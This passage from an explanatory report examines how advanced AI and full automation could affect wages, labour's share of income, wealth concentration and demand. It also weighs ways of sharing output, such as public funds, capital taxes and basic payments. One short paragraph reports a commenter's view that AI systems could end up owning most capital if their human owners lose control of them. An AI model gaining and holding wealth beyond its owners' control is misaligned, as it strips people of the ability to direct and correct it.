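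The most important number to track is the failure rate per step. Building the 4-million-atom arm in carbon pairs would take two million steps. To finish even a third of the arms without a fault, the failure rate would have to fall from one in 15 to about one in two million, unless the machine could find and repair its own mistakes. Blue and colleagues have removed one stray silicon atom in this way, so repair is possible in at least the simplest case. A tool that can pick up a new load and be used again would be an equally large advance, because a factory cannot run on tools that work only once. Any of these results at room temperature, or from a laboratory with no stake in the company, would be just as large an advance.

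Slow progress since 1992 has been only weak evidence against APM, because so few people were working on it. Human-level AI would end that shortage, since it could design and simulate thousands of tools and run as many microscopes as factories could build. If it worked on the problem for several years and still had neither a reusable tool nor a failure rate below one in a thousand, the obstacle would almost certainly be physical.

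## Work out what happens to wages

Most people today live mainly on wages, which automation could raise or lower. Machines take over tasks that people are paid to do, but firms also give each worker more machines to work with, which raises the value of the tasks that machines can't do.

### The race between automation and capital

Korinek and Suh (2024), in *Scenarios for the Transition to AGI*, model these two effects as a race. They break all work into very small tasks, such as reading the expression on a student's face, and rank the tasks by how much computing a machine needs to do them. People can do every task, while machines can do only those below a difficulty limit that rises as technology improves. They combine the tasks using the weak-link formula given earlier.

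As long as labour is scarce, everyone works on the tasks that machines can't do, and the wage is

w = [(1 − Φ) × Y/L]^(1/σ)

Here Φ is the share of tasks that machines can do, Y is output, L is the number of workers and σ is the elasticity of substitution between tasks. The formula sets the wage in an economy without machines at 1. Automation raises Y, which pushes the wage up. It also shrinks 1 − Φ, so workers crowd into fewer tasks, which pushes the wage down. The table shows the result when σ is 0.5 and a machine does as much as one person at any task it can do.

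| Share of tasks machines can do | Wage with 10 machines per worker | Wage with 100 machines per worker |
|---|---|---|
| None | 1 | 1 |
| 50% | 3.3 | 3.9 |
| 70% | 4.7 | 10 |
| 90% | 1.2 | 30 |
| 100% | 1 | 1 |

With ten machines per worker, the wage peaks when machines can do about 70 percent of tasks. With 100, the peak is much higher and comes at about 90 percent. Labour stays scarce only if there are more than Φ/(1 − Φ) machines per worker, where Φ is the share of tasks machines can do. That threshold is nine machines at 90 percent automation and 99 at 99 percent. If automation raises the threshold above the number of machines available, some people have to compete with machines for the same tasks, and everyone's wage falls to what a machine earns. When machines can do every task, this happens however many machines there are.

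Wages can rise for ever only if some tasks always need people and the share of such tasks doesn't shrink too quickly. Suppose this share shrinks at a rate m each year, and let G be the long-run growth rate of the stock of machines. If m is less than (1 − σ)G, wages grow at m/(1 − σ), so faster automation speeds up wage growth. If m is between (1 − σ)G and G, wages still grow, at (G − m)/σ, but faster automation slows their growth. If m is greater than G, wages collapse. Korinek and Suh use values of 18 percent for G and 0.5 for σ. With these values, wages grow 2 percent a year if m is 1 percent and 12 percent a year if m is 12 percent, and they collapse if m is above 18 percent.

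Korinek and Suh simulate four futures:

| Scenario | What machines can do | Wages |
|---|---|---|
| Business as usual | The share of tasks left to people shrinks 1% a year and never reaches zero | Rise about 2% a year without end |
| AGI in 20 years | Everything after 20 years | Rise slightly, then collapse before year 20 |
| AGI in five years | Everything after five years | Collapse after about three years |
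| Bout of automation | Many tasks within a few years, but some always need people | Collapse early and start to recover around year 9 |

Korinek and Suh's starting values imply that the collapse cuts the wage from 1.40 to 0.50, a fall of nearly two thirds. In the two AGI scenarios, the wage then stays flat while output grows 18 percent a year. This result depends on the assumption that technology improves only by automating tasks. When they let machines do research as well, better methods raise wages.

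A scarce resource has the opposite effect. If a tenth of income goes to a fixed input such as minerals, wages peak after about ten years even under business as usual, and labour stops being scarce after 25 years. A tenth is at least twice natural resources' share of income today, so the real effect would probably be slower.

It is hard to tell from history whether some tasks will always need people. New jobs keep appearing, but Korinek and Suh argue that these recombine old tasks. Writing prompts for an AI system, for example, consists of deciding what one wants, typing, reading and judging the result. The brain's computing power is also finite, which suggests a limit to how difficult human work can be. Nottingham adds in *Under what conditions do humans lose wage share?* that high wages give firms a reason to automate, but in Korinek and Suh's model the pace of automation does not respond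 to wages. Societies could also choose to keep some jobs human, such as those of priests and judges. In the model, enough such jobs would keep wages rising even when full automation was possible, though output would be lower.

### What it would cost to replace a worker

The test forecast starts at full automation, when a worker earns what a machine would earn for the same work. In *We Won't be Missed* (2025), the Yale economist Pascual Restrepo works out what that means when the machine is a computer. He assumes that AI can do all work given enough compute, and that the supply of compute keeps growing. Some work, such as producing energy and food, is essential to growth. Other work, such as live performance and hospitality, could stay at its present level without holding the economy back.

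Compute eventually does all the essential work, though people may still do some of it too. A person's real wage is then

wage = value of a unit of compute × units of compute needed to replace the person

Wages stay above zero because an hour of human work frees compute for something else. People may also be the only ones doing some of the less essential work, but they earn less than the compute to do it would cost, since otherwise firms would automate it.

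Suppose that an AI needs 30 units of compute, at $1 each, to do an hour of a bookkeeper's work, and that making a loaf of bread takes one unit of machine labour. The table shows what happens when the bookkeeper's pay falls to a tenth of its original level for different reasons.

| | Hourly pay | Price of a loaf | Loaves an hour's pay buys |
|---|---|---|---|
| Starting point | $30 | $1.00 | 30 |
| Compute becomes 10 times cheaper | $3 | $0.10 | 30 |
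| AI needs a tenth as much compute for bookkeeping, but not for baking | $3 | $1.00 | 3 |
| Starting point, with 50 cents of land rent in each loaf | $30 | $1.50 | 20 |
| Compute becomes 10 times cheaper, with the same rent | $3 | $0.60 | 5 |

Cheaper compute doesn't hurt the bookkeeper if it makes everything else cheaper at the same pace. Better bookkeeping software does a lot of harm, but if AI also became ten times more efficient at baking, the bookkeeper could buy 30 loaves again. Land rent that stays the same while pay falls also does a lot of harm.

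Labour's share of income tends to zero because the supply of compute grows while the supply of people hardly does. Restrepo puts the world's current computing capacity at about 10²¹ operations a second. If a brain is equivalent to 10¹⁵, the middle of the range described earlier, eight billion brains are equivalent to 8 × 10²⁴. Compute would have to grow 8,000-fold to match them, and labour could then still receive up to half of all income. After another hundredfold growth, it could receive at most about 1 percent. If plain computing capacity kept growing at its recent rate of 2.6-fold a year, the first stage would take about nine years and the second about five.

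Restrepo also argues that AGI cannot make workers as a group poorer. If it did, some of them could set up a zone without AGI, work as before and earn their old wages. Yet wages fall by nearly two thirds in Korinek and Suh's simulations. Restrepo starts from an economy without compute or any other capital, whereas Korinek and Suh start with workers who already use machines. Renting those machines costs about three times as much after full automation, so workers in the zone would end up with the same reduced wage as everyone else. Restrepo concedes that the argument fails if the zone has to compete with the AGI economy for land or energy, but expects AI to make more of both available.

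How suddenly pay falls depends on whether compute is scarce when AI learns to do a job. If it is scarce, firms automate the job gradually and workers shift to their remaining tasks. If it is plentiful, firms automate each task as soon as the software works, and a worker's pay drops on the day AI masters the last one. Epoch AI's *Economic impact of AI* includes an estimate that the memory shipped through 2027 could run 33 to 171 million copies of a leading model at once, or billions of copies of efficient open models. If one copy working around the clock replaces four people, the leading models could replace 130 to 680 million. That is a minority of the world's workers, so gradual automation is more likely at first, unless the efficient open models turn out to be good enough.

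### Comparative advantage

Economists often answer fears about wages with the principle of comparative advantage, which says that people can gain by trading even with someone who is better at everything. Suppose a robot can bake 100 loaves or mend 100 shirts in an hour, while a person can bake one loaf or mend five shirts. The robot's owner gives up one loaf for every shirt the robot mends, so the owner would swap a loaf for a mended shirt. A person who mends five shirts can swap them for five loaves instead of baking one. The robot is 20 times better at mending, but the person still gains by specialising in it.

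The principle doesn't determine how much those shirts will buy. If a robot costs $3.32 an hour, like the cheaper one in the earlier cost table, mending five shirts is worth about 17 cents. That still buys five loaves if robot time is the only cost of making bread. If each loaf also needs $1 of land, an eight-hour day of mending buys about one and a quarter loaves. Someone with no land to grow wheat can't avoid that cost by baking at home.

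Matthew Barnett makes this argument in Epoch AI's *AGI could drive wages below subsistence level*, and puts the chance that wages fall below what a person needs to survive at one in three by 2045 and two in three by 2125. These are guesses, but the reasoning behind them can be tested with a standard formula for output:

Y = A × L^a × K^b × W^c

L is labour, including AI workers, K is other capital, W is land and A is the level of technology. The exponents a, b and c add up to 1, and here they are 0.6, 0.35 and 0.05. If AI multiplies the supply of labour by ten before anyone builds more factories or railways, wages fall by 60 percent. If labour and capital both grow a hundredfold while the amount of land stays the same, wages fall by only 21 percent, and a 26 percent improvement in technology would make up for it.

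The early years therefore look more dangerous for wages than the later shortage of land, unless land is much harder to replace than the formula assumes. Barnett accepts that technology could outpace the shortage for many years, but expects progress to eventually reach physical limits. Productivity growth of 1 percent a year for 30,000 years would multiply output per worker by about 10¹²⁹, more than the number of atoms in the observable universe.

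In the past, wages could not stay below subsistence for long, because people starved and workers became scarcer. AI workers would remove that floor, since they need only energy. On Binder's server figures, an AI already uses about 0.4 kilowatt-hours per hour of human-equivalent work, while a human body running at 100 watts day and night uses about 0.44 per hour worked. Growing food also uses sunlight far less efficiently than solar panels do, so AIs would have a large advantage if they competed with people for land.

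### Falling prices and people who trade with each other

Critics of this argument say that goods would become cheap along with labour. The fixed-share test used earlier for prices shows how much that would help. If wages and all costs except the fixed share f fall k-fold, workers' purchasing power is multiplied by

1/(1 + f(k − 1))

If f is 1 percent, a tenfold fall in wages reduces purchasing power by 8 percent and a hundredfold fall halves it. If f is 10 percent, the same falls reduce it by 47 and 91 percent. Lower prices can offset most of the damage for manufactured goods, but not for housing. IBTimes UK's *US Payrolls Remain Virtually Flat in November as Unemployment Holds at 4%* gives average hourly pay as $38.10. At that rate, the new house priced earlier costs about 17,500 hours of work. If pay fell to the robot's $3.32 an hour, and all labour and materials became ten times cheaper,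 the house would cost about 54,500 hours. The calculation leaves out new production methods, which could improve these figures.

The reply that AI will raise wages because it is capital does not hold for machines that can work without people, since these add to the supply of labour. Capital has raised wages throughout the industrial era, and in the formula above, ten times as much of it would more than double them. But a power loom still needed a weaver. AI that can work without people would be more like an automatic telephone exchange, which did not need an operator.

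Critics also say that people who cannot compete with machines could go on trading with one another, as in the zone without AGI. This works for people who own their land and tools. Someone who owns a farm could grow food as before, or rent the land to a data centre and live on the income, but tenants who own nothing could do neither. Restrepo calculates that the total of wages and income from land and other scarce resources would still rise, so the danger is greatest for people who have only their labour to sell.

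Low wages need not mean low living standards. In *Life after work*, Barnett, Besiroglu and Erdil (2025) expect wages to collapse while most people become much better off, because people can also live on investments and government payments.

### Horses

People who expect wages to collapse often compare workers to horses. Tractors and lorries could not do everything a horse could, and farmers who had them could still have found work for horses. Most farmers gave up their horses anyway, because the work was no longer worth the feed and the land that grew it. Barnett makes the same argument about people.

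*The economics of transformative AI* gives Korinek's argument that no economic law makes technology create jobs. He says technology created jobs while people were the scarcest input, and that full automation would end that scarcity. If he is right, two centuries of rising wages may not count against the comparison.

The comparison with horses is much weaker as a forecast of how people would live, because people can own machines, vote for pensions and trade with each other. Some horses also kept their jobs, in racing and riding, because customers wanted horses.

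### Services that people want from people

Customers may also want people to do some jobs. Alex Imas, an economist at the University of Chicago and Google DeepMind, argues in *What will be scarce?* that such demand could keep many people in work. Imas calls this part of the economy the relational sector. It includes teachers, nurses, therapists, performers and waiters, whose presence is part of what the customer pays for. Starbucks, for example, automated more of its coffee-making to save money, then decided this was a mistake and began hiring more baristas.

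The argument depends on how spending changes as people get richer. About 40 percent of American workers farmed in 1900 and fewer than 2 percent do now, because food became cheap and people spent their extra income on other things. Imas cites a study in which rising incomes explained over three quarters of such shifts between industries, and falling prices about a quarter. In 2022 the richest fifth of American households spent 4.3 times as much overall as the poorest fifth, and the gap was wider for restaurant meals, entertainment and education.

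In experiments Imas has also run, people offered roughly twice as much for a product when they learned that others, chosen at random, could not have it. In a study of art prints, being the only copy raised the value of human-made work by 44 percent and AI-generated work by 21 percent. This is good evidence that people value rarity more when a person made the object, but we can infer little from it about nursing or teaching, where the buyer mostly wants a result.

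The relational sector employs nearly 50 million Americans, about 30 percent of workers. But that figure counts whole jobs, including routine tasks that machines could take over. Imas claims only that the sector will remain a substantial part of rich economies, and accepts that labour's share of income may fall. Countries that depend on manufacturing goods for richer ones could do much worse.

Restrepo doubts that the human touch would protect many jobs. An AI therapist might be available at any hour, know the patient perfectly and never tire. Few parents would refuse the best available diagnosis for a sick child just because it came from a machine. On this view, enough machine service makes up for the lack of a person, so the cost of that service limits what a person can earn. The argument is strong for services people use to get well or learn something. It is weak for football, because a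 match between robots would be a different event, however well they played.

Philip Trammell explores how far the remaining demand could go in Forethought's *Is labor a luxury in the long run?* (2026). Suppose a person's satisfaction is

u = 10(1 − e^(−K)) + (1 − e^(−L))

where K is the amount of machine-made goods and L the amount of human service. Machines can provide up to ten units of satisfaction and people only one, so the preference for people is mild. Yet if L stays at 1, labour receives 9 percent of spending when K is 1, 52 percent when K is 5 and 99 percent when K is 10. Everyone has so many machine-made goods by then that more are worth almost nothing.

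Trammell still thinks the labour share will probably fall towards zero, mainly because people keep inventing new things to buy. An economist in Mongolia a thousand years ago could have predicted that people would tire of horses, cheese and yurts and spend nearly everything on singers, but later generations bought cars and phones. Original Coca-Cola's share of American soda sales fell from over half in 1940 to under a fifth now because so many other drinks appeared. Human services also take up the customer's time, so they lose appeal as other ways to spend that time improve. Many people prefer a self-driving taxi to one with a driver, and would not switch back even if the driver cost nothing.

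Historical evidence favours Trammell on the labour share. At any given time, richer households spend a larger part of their budgets on labour-intensive goods, but the economist Joachim Hubmer found that new uses for machines outweighed this effect in recent decades, so the American labour share fell even as the country grew richer.

Wages could be good even if labour received a small share of income. If labour received 5 percent of an economy 100 times the size of today's, instead of about 60 percent of today's, total wages would be about eight times what they are now. But wages alone could pay for the test forecast's hundredfold rise in consumption only if labour kept its present share. With a 5 percent share, most of the money would have to come from elsewhere.

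### What employment and pay show so far

American employers cut 6,000 jobs in November 2026, but unemployment fell to 4 percent, according to the Los Angeles Times' *U.S. loses jobs, but unemployment falls to 4%* (2026). Hourly pay, not adjusted for inflation, was 3 percent higher than a year earlier, the smallest rise in almost six years. Much of this has little to do with AI. Retirement and a crackdown on immigration have reduced the number of people looking for work, and uncertainty over trade policy held back hiring in 2025. Spending on AI has created jobs in factories and construction.

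The clearest sign of a possible AI effect is among young workers. Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen (2026), in *Canaries in the Coal Mine?*, used payroll records covering millions of Americans up to June 2026. They found no widespread job losses, but employment of people aged 22 to 25 in the occupations most exposed to AI was 19 percent lower than if it had kept pace with employment of young people in less exposed work. According to Search Engine Journal's *The Junior Hiring Gap Your 2027 Marketing Budget Should Name*, employment since November 2022 had fallen about 11 percent in the more exposed group and grown about 10 percent in the other, which gives the 19 percent gap (0.89 / 1.10 = 0.81). Experienced workers showed no such gap.

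Firms mostly hired fewer young people instead of dismissing them. The gap appeared mainly where AI replaces tasks, while employment held steady or grew where AI helps workers with them. In an earlier version, Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen (2025) found a 16 percent relative decline after allowing for changes that affected whole firms, and the decline remained when they left out technology companies.

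Other evidence makes it harder to attribute the whole gap to AI. Controlling for workers' education roughly halves it. Brynjolfsson and colleagues do not claim to have measured a causal effect. *Рынок труда отреагировал на ИИ ещё до запуска ChatGPT* (2026), a Russian article about a January working paper, reports that the risk of unemployment in exposed American occupations began rising in early 2022, months before ChatGPT's release. Graduates from 2021 onwards were also less likely than earlier ones to enter such jobs. The working paper points to wider economic changes that were already affecting these occupations. But the gap among young workers has kept widening since August 2025, which an earlier shock would not easily explain.

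Atkinson and Yamco (2026), in *Young Workers' Employment Drops in Occupations with High AI Exposure*, also found a link between AI exposure and falling employment only among younger workers, and concluded that the effect on overall unemployment was slight. Brookings' *New data show no AI jobs apocalypse for now* reports that the mix of occupations in the United States stayed broadly stable in the 33 months after ChatGPT's release.

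Studies disagree about pay. Brynjolfsson and colleagues found that firms adjusted employment much more than pay. Edlich and Slok (2026), in *The Impact of AI on the U.S. Labor Market*, found a 6.7 percent decline in real wage growth in occupations that use AI heavily, and no detectable effect on employment. Edlich and Slok, who work for the investment firm Apollo, compared 321 occupations up to 2025, using records of what people ask Claude to do. They found the largest effects among low-paid service workers, whose pay had risen unusually fast after the pandemic, so some slowdown was likely anyway. A study of whole occupations can also miss a fall in hiring that affects only the youngest workers.

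These figures don't rule out a later collapse, because wages in Korinek and Suh's 20-year scenario also rise before they collapse. Imas told the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel that economists do not know how strongly demand for most goods responds to price, and that the main American database of job tasks is out of date. Without better data on both, nobody can say whether workers who lose office jobs will find customers for anything else they can do.

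## Work out who would receive the output

Wages alone would not pay for a hundredfold rise in consumption, so most of the money would have to come to households from what they own or from governments. Working out who would get it requires an estimate of labour's share of income after automation, data on who owns the machines, land and AI firms, and a projection of what those owners would save and leave to their heirs.

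### Who owns the capital today

Wealth is everything a household owns minus its debts. In the second quarter of 2026, the richest 1 percent of US households held 32.5 percent of the country's household wealth, the next 9 percent held 36.4 percent, the next 40 percent held 28.8 percent and the bottom half held 2.3 percent (Beren, 2026, *The Top 1% Now Hold 32.5% of U.S. Household Wealth*). The richest 1 percent's share is the highest since records began in 1989.

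Company shares and investment funds are most people's closest equivalent to owning robots and data centres, and they are more concentrated still. The top 1 percent owns about 51 percent of them, according to Beren, and FRED's *Share of Corporate Equities and Mutual Fund Shares* (2026) puts the bottom half's holding at 1.1 percent. Much of what the bottom half owns is housing, which doesn't produce robots or electricity.

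As a rough calculation, suppose the labour share falls from 60 to 5 percent, and the bottom half of households earns a quarter of all wages (a made-up figure) both before and after. Today those households would receive about 16 percent of national income, nearly all of it from work. After automation they would receive 3.4 percent if they owned 2.3 percent of the capital, and 2.3 percent if they owned 1.1 percent. The table shows their income before taxes and government payments, as a multiple of what they receive today.

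| Total output, compared with today | Bottom half owns 2.3% of capital | Bottom half owns 1.1% of capital |
|---|---|---|
| 1 time | 0.2 | 0.1 |
| 3 times | 0.6 | 0.4 |
| 10 times | 2.2 | 1.4 |
| 100 times | 22 | 14 |

If output grew a hundredfold, even the poorer half would become much richer, though far less than 100 times richer. But they would be worse off until output had risen about fivefold in the better case or sevenfold in the worse one, which would take seven or eight years on Binder's figures. The labour share would probably fall over several years rather than all at once, which would soften the loss, but about a quarter of Americans have no wealth and would have only their wages.

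The wealth figures are estimates. The Federal Reserve surveys households every three years, and statisticians fill in the quarters between (*Distributional Financial Accounts Overview*). In *The new K-shaped economy splits the rich from the ultra-rich* (Osmonbekov, 2026), the economist Eric Zwick points out that the statisticians also assume every group holds the same mix of shares, so the figures can't show who owns the AI companies. The article reports that the richest 0.1 percent, about 137,000 households worth an average of $204 million each, hold nearly as much in shares and funds as the rest of the top 1 percent combined.

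### Why the gap could keep growing

In 2013 the economist Thomas Piketty argued that inequality tends to grow from one generation to the next because the rich save more of their income and earn higher returns on their savings. Most economists doubted this as an account of the past. When owners add machines and the number of workers stays the same, each extra machine earns less and each worker earns more, which counteracts the growth in inequality.

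Trammell and Patel argue in *Capital in the 22nd Century* that Piketty was wrong about the past but will probably be right about the future. Once robots can do the work, adding machines no longer makes workers scarcer, so nothing pulls capital owners' income back down. Moll, Rachel and Restrepo (2022) had already argued that automation benefits people who own capital as well as those with valuable skills.

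Trammell measures inequality with the Gini coefficient, which is 0 when everyone has the same amount and 1 when one person has everything. In the United States it is 0.42 for incomes before redistribution, 0.75 for wealth, and probably well over 0.9 for shares. The highest income Gini recorded for any country is 0.63, in South Africa in 2014. If nearly all income came from capital, the income Gini would rise towards those for wealth and shares.

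After that, differences in saving would become the main source of inequality, and fast growth would magnify their effect. Take two families with equal fortunes, one reinvesting 90 percent of its returns and the other 50 percent. If capital earns 5 percent a year, the thriftier family is about a third richer after 15 years. If capital earns 40 percent, it is more than six times as rich.

Trammell expects the rich to earn higher returns too, because the fastest-growing firms often stay private and accept only large investors. Private firms held 8 percent of American corporate capital in 2000 and hold 19 percent now. Today new founders regularly become richer than people with old fortunes, so the richest group changes somewhat over time, but that would stop if the entrepreneurs were AI systems that investors owned.

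Inheritance would matter more if people could no longer earn wages. Young people can now save from their wages, however little their parents own. Without that option, a child's wealth would depend on how much the parents owned and passed on, and a family that spent its fortune could never earn it back. Trammell expects more families to use trusts that stop heirs from spending too fast. Charitable foundations could also grow indefinitely. American foundations must generally spend 5 percent of their assets a year, which would barely slow their growth if those assets earned many times that.

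Albrecht (2026), in *Will AI Prove Piketty Right?*, objects that the labour share would fall to zero only under extreme conditions. Either people must be useless at everything compared with machines, or capital must keep earning enough to be worth accumulating, however much of it exists. Savers want perhaps 3 to 5 percent a year to put off spending. They also have to recover the value that AI hardware loses when better hardware appears, which Albrecht thinks could raise the return they need to about 33 percent a year. If returns fell below that, accumulation would stop, and labour might keep 20 or 30 percent of income.

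This is a fair point about the very long run, when land or energy might run short, but it is less persuasive for the first 15 years. At the slow end of Binder's range, an economy that reinvests everything doubles every 1.2 years, which implies a return of about 58 percent a year after wear. Subtracting another 30 points for obsolescence would still leave far more than savers demand. Inequality could also become extreme without labour's share of income reaching zero.

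A commenter on Trammell's essay, who helped write the *Gradual Disempowerment* paper, objects instead that AI systems would end up owning most of the capital because they would understand new investments better than people do. That depends on whether the law lets AI systems own property and whether their human owners keep control of them. If it happened, today's rich would lose out along with everyone else.

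### Whether anyone could buy the output

According to a popular argument, mass job loss would defeat itself because firms need customers and customers need wages. Imas, in *Can advanced AI lead to negative economic growth?*, tests this with a story about an island of 100 workers and 10 owners who live on fish and coconuts. When machines take over the fishing, the workers move to the coconut groves and may be better off than before. When machines take over the groves too, the workers have no income. The owners each want only ten fish and ten coconuts a day, so the island buys 200 items although the machines could produce 10,000.

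The story needs owners who already have enough and who spend little of any extra income. In Imas's worked example, workers spend 90 cents of each extra dollar and owners spend 20 cents. Households also spend a basic amount whatever their income. If firms make only what people buy, output is

Y = basic spending / (1 − share of an extra dollar that people spend)

With a labour share of 60 percent, people spend 62 cents of the average extra dollar, so basic spending of 38 gives output of 38/0.38, or 100. If the labour share falls to 5 percent, they spend only 23.5 cents. Prices fall by 30 percent, but people soon have enough of everything, so basic spending rises only to 40. Output falls by nearly half, to 40/0.765, or about 52.

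The result depends on the assumptions about how much owners spend and how much people want. Output would not fall if owners spent 58 cents of each extra dollar, or if cheaper goods roughly doubled basic spending. Imas uses lighting as an example of something people eventually want no more of, but the British figures given earlier suggest that people reached that point very late.

The example also leaves out investment, which matters more. When Imas adds it, output stays at its old level only if more than half of it is invested. Imas calls this unrealistic unless there are many more profitable things to invest in. But an industrial explosion would provide them, and in Binder's model, about half of output is reinvested. A demand collapse is therefore most plausible where AI has replaced office workers but robots and factories cannot yet absorb the owners' savings.

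Even so, Imas thinks output is unlikely to shrink. The labour share would probably fall more gradually than in the example, and people keep finding new things to want, as they did with air conditioning and foreign travel. Governments would probably also respond with payments or shorter working weeks before output fell. Trammell, whom Patel interviewed together with Imas, expects owners to save heavily, but savings used to buy robots are also demand for robots. The top 10 percent of American earners already accounted for nearly half of consumer spending in mid-2025, according to CBS News.

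A slower decline is possible if workers' savings pay for new machines. Imas describes a model by Seth Benzell and colleagues in which automation lowers young people's wages, so they save less and the stock of capital shrinks. In one simulation, national income rises 7.8 percent, then falls to 4.2 percent below where it started. The loss disappears when people save much more of their income.

According to *Automation, Savings, and Breakaway to a Post-Labour Economy* (Edhan and Hellman, 2026), an economy escapes this trap once the owners of machines save enough from their own income to pay for further automation. If owners received 95 percent of output and saved half, they could invest 47.5 percent of output, about as much as Binder's model needs. They could then keep the economy growing without workers' spending. So firms' need for customers is poor protection for people who lose their wages,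 who could become poorer while output boomed.

### What a basic payment would cost

Suppose a government paid its people a total of a third of today's output every year, adjusted for inflation. In the United States, that would be roughly $30,000 a person each year. Fast growth would eventually make this very cheap, but not at first. The dates below are based on Binder's figures.

| Years after full automation | Output, compared with today | Cost of the payment as a share of output |
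|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 time | 33% |
| 4.3 | 2 times | 17% |
| 6.6 | 4 times | 8% |
| 8.9 | 10 times | 3% |
| 14.5 | 100 times | 0.3% |

The payment takes the whole third on the first day, just when investors want as much as they can get to build factories. Tax revenue might also be falling. Trammell notes that most governments tax wages more heavily than income from capital. If a government takes 30 percent of wages and 15 percent of capital income, it collects 24 percent of output when the labour share is 60 percent, but only about 16 percent when the labour share is 5 percent.

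A fixed payment would end poverty as people understand it now, but it would not let everyone share in the growth. After output had risen a hundredfold, people living on the payment would still have a third of what the average person produces today. If the government instead always paid out a third of each year's output, each person would by then receive 33 times today's average output. Shulman's prediction that people would become hundreds of times richer assumes this second kind of payment.

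### Ways of sharing the output

**Cash payments** are simple and quick, and people can spend them on what they need. They also support demand if it is at risk of collapsing. But a legislature can cut them in any budget, and they give recipients no assets. Where the number of homes is fixed, landlords could raise rents and take much of the money.

**A public fund** would own shares in companies and pay everyone a dividend. Imas favours this because income would grow with the economy and people could both spend and invest. He adds that people should not be able to sell their stakes, since some would lose them through need, bad luck or fraud. Alaska already pays its residents a yearly dividend from a fund it built with oil money.

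The timing of such a fund's purchases matters a great deal. If capital is worth three times yearly output, buying a tenth of it would cost about 30 percent of one year's output, or 3 percent a year for ten years. If 95 percent of income went to capital after automation, that tenth would earn 9.5 percent of output. Once output had risen 100-fold, the fund could reinvest half its earnings and still pay out nearly five times what the country produces today. The purchase would cost more if share prices already reflected the coming boom.

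The fund would have to keep reinvesting to maintain its share of the country's capital. If it paid out all its earnings while the rest of the country's capital grew a hundredfold, its share would shrink from a tenth to about a thousandth. Politicians are also tempted to use such funds for other spending. Alaska's governor halved the dividend in 2016 to help fill a budget gap. A fund that could buy only listed shares would also miss the private firms that Trammell expects to grow fastest.

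**Taxes on capital** would reach most of the income, and Trammell thinks steeply progressive ones would be essentially the only way to stop wealth from concentrating. Taxing large inheritances should do less harm, because about half of what people leave is money they had meant to spend before they died.

Redistribution can slow growth. Suppose capital earns 60 percent a year and owners reinvest half, so the economy grows 30 percent a year and is 51 times larger after 15 years. If the government takes a quarter of income and the recipients spend it all, growth falls to 22.5 percent and the economy is only 21 times larger. If the government instead reinvests half of what it takes, growth stays at 30 percent. The recipients then have less to spend for about 12 years than if they had received the full amount, and more after that.

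Capital can also move abroad. If an investor moves all new investment from one country to another, the second country has twice as much of that investor's capital after about eight years at 5 percent returns, or less than a year at 60 percent. Robot factories also would not need a skilled workforce nearby. Trammell therefore thinks international agreement is necessary, but expects it to become harder because a country that attracted most of the world's capital might soon be too powerful for the others to punish.

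Albrecht adds that a tax on capital can fall on workers. If savers insist on a certain return after tax, they invest in fewer machines until the return before tax has risen enough to give them that return, and workers with fewer machines earn less. This is a strong objection to heavy capital taxes while most people still live on wages. It would be much weaker under full automation, because machines would no longer be what makes workers productive.

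**Taxes on consumption** avoid this problem. A flat rate that never changes, with the proceeds shared equally, would not discourage saving, because the tax takes the same fraction whenever people spend. But it would let fortunes keep growing, and owners who expected a later government to lower the rate could put off spending until then. The rate would also have to be very high at first. If half of output went into new machines, paying out a third of output would take two thirds of all spending on consumption.

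**Taxes on compute** are attractive because large data centres are few and easy to find, but these taxes cover too little. Compute made up only about a sixth of the cheaper robot's hourly cost, and firms would move data centres abroad or use less compute. Growiec, Prettner and Szkróbka (2026), in *Redistributive Policies for the Times of Transformative AI*, compare many such proposals, including state-issued permits for computers and robots. They expect software to be easy to copy and the machines that run it to stay scarce, so nearly all income would go to the owners of computers and robots. They conclude that only policies that share out that income can permanently reduce inequality, whether by giving everyone capital or by linking a basic income to taxes on capital.

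Land and minerals cannot move abroad, and taxing them does not reduce their supply. But natural resources earn only about 5 percent of income, so even a tax that took all their earnings would not raise the equivalent of a third of today's output until the economy had grown almost sevenfold.

**Free public services** would guarantee particular things, such as a doctor, a school place or a home, and landlords could not capture their value by raising rents, as they could with cash payments. Machine labour would make most of these services cheaper to provide every year. But they fail when officials choose badly, because people cannot take their money elsewhere, and land in a crowded city would stay scarce even if construction were free. Services that rely on human workers would also become relatively expensive, an effect called cost disease, so a government might quietly replace nurses with machines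 to save money. Combining cash for ordinary purchases with public housing and medicine seems better than either alone.

### Governments that no longer need their citizens

All these schemes need a government that wants to share. Binder's comparison with oil states is one reason to doubt that it would, and *The Intelligence Curse*, a 2025 essay series by Luke Drago and Rudolf Laine, makes the same case. Governments and companies now invest in schools, health and roads partly because productive people bring them money. If machines produced everything, that motive would disappear, and robot soldiers could put down protests.

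The evidence from oil states is mixed. The political scientist Michael Ross compared 113 states between 1971 and 1997 and found that those relying on oil exports tended to be less democratic. Stephen Haber and Victor Menaldo later followed countries over much longer periods and found that becoming more dependent on oil or minerals did not make them more authoritarian. Some oil states may have been authoritarian before they came to depend on oil.

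Norway was already a stable democracy when it found oil in 1969, and it put much of the money into a public fund. Botswana has held regular elections while relying largely on diamond income. The United Arab Emirates gives its citizens generous benefits but little say in government, and most of its residents are foreigners who do not receive those benefits.

These cases suggest that institutions built before the money arrives can survive it. They do not show that the same would be true with AI, because oil states still need workers and soldiers, even if they hire them from abroad, while a fully automated state would need neither.

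Trammell is more hopeful, and expects sharing to become easier while democracy lasts, because governments would no longer have to let people keep most of their income so that they work hard, and voters find inherited wealth harder to justify than earnings. Trammell also suggests that citizens might keep some power because many of them could do great damage, for example with engineered viruses. The commenter from *Gradual Disempowerment* replies that viruses kill people, not machines, and that a state that feared its population would have a reason to control it more tightly or keep it small. The reply seems right, and such a threat would be a terrible basis for a constitution anyway.

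Sharing the output would be most expensive in the first years, when workers could still strike and governments still relied on their taxes. Later it would cost almost nothing, but citizens would have much less power to demand it. That is a strong reason to set up a fund or a legal right to payments before full automation.

Many economists now want governments to prepare. On 13 July 2026 more than 200 economists and AI researchers, including 16 Nobel laureates, published an open letter, according to Stanford Digital Economy Lab's *We Must Act Now* (2026). Erik Brynjolfsson, Ajay Agrawal, Anton Korinek and Tom Cunningham organised the letter. Two days later, Axios' *Top economists issue warning on AI's implications* (2026) reported that nearly 2,000 people had signed, including Paul Krugman on the left and Tyler Cowen on the right.

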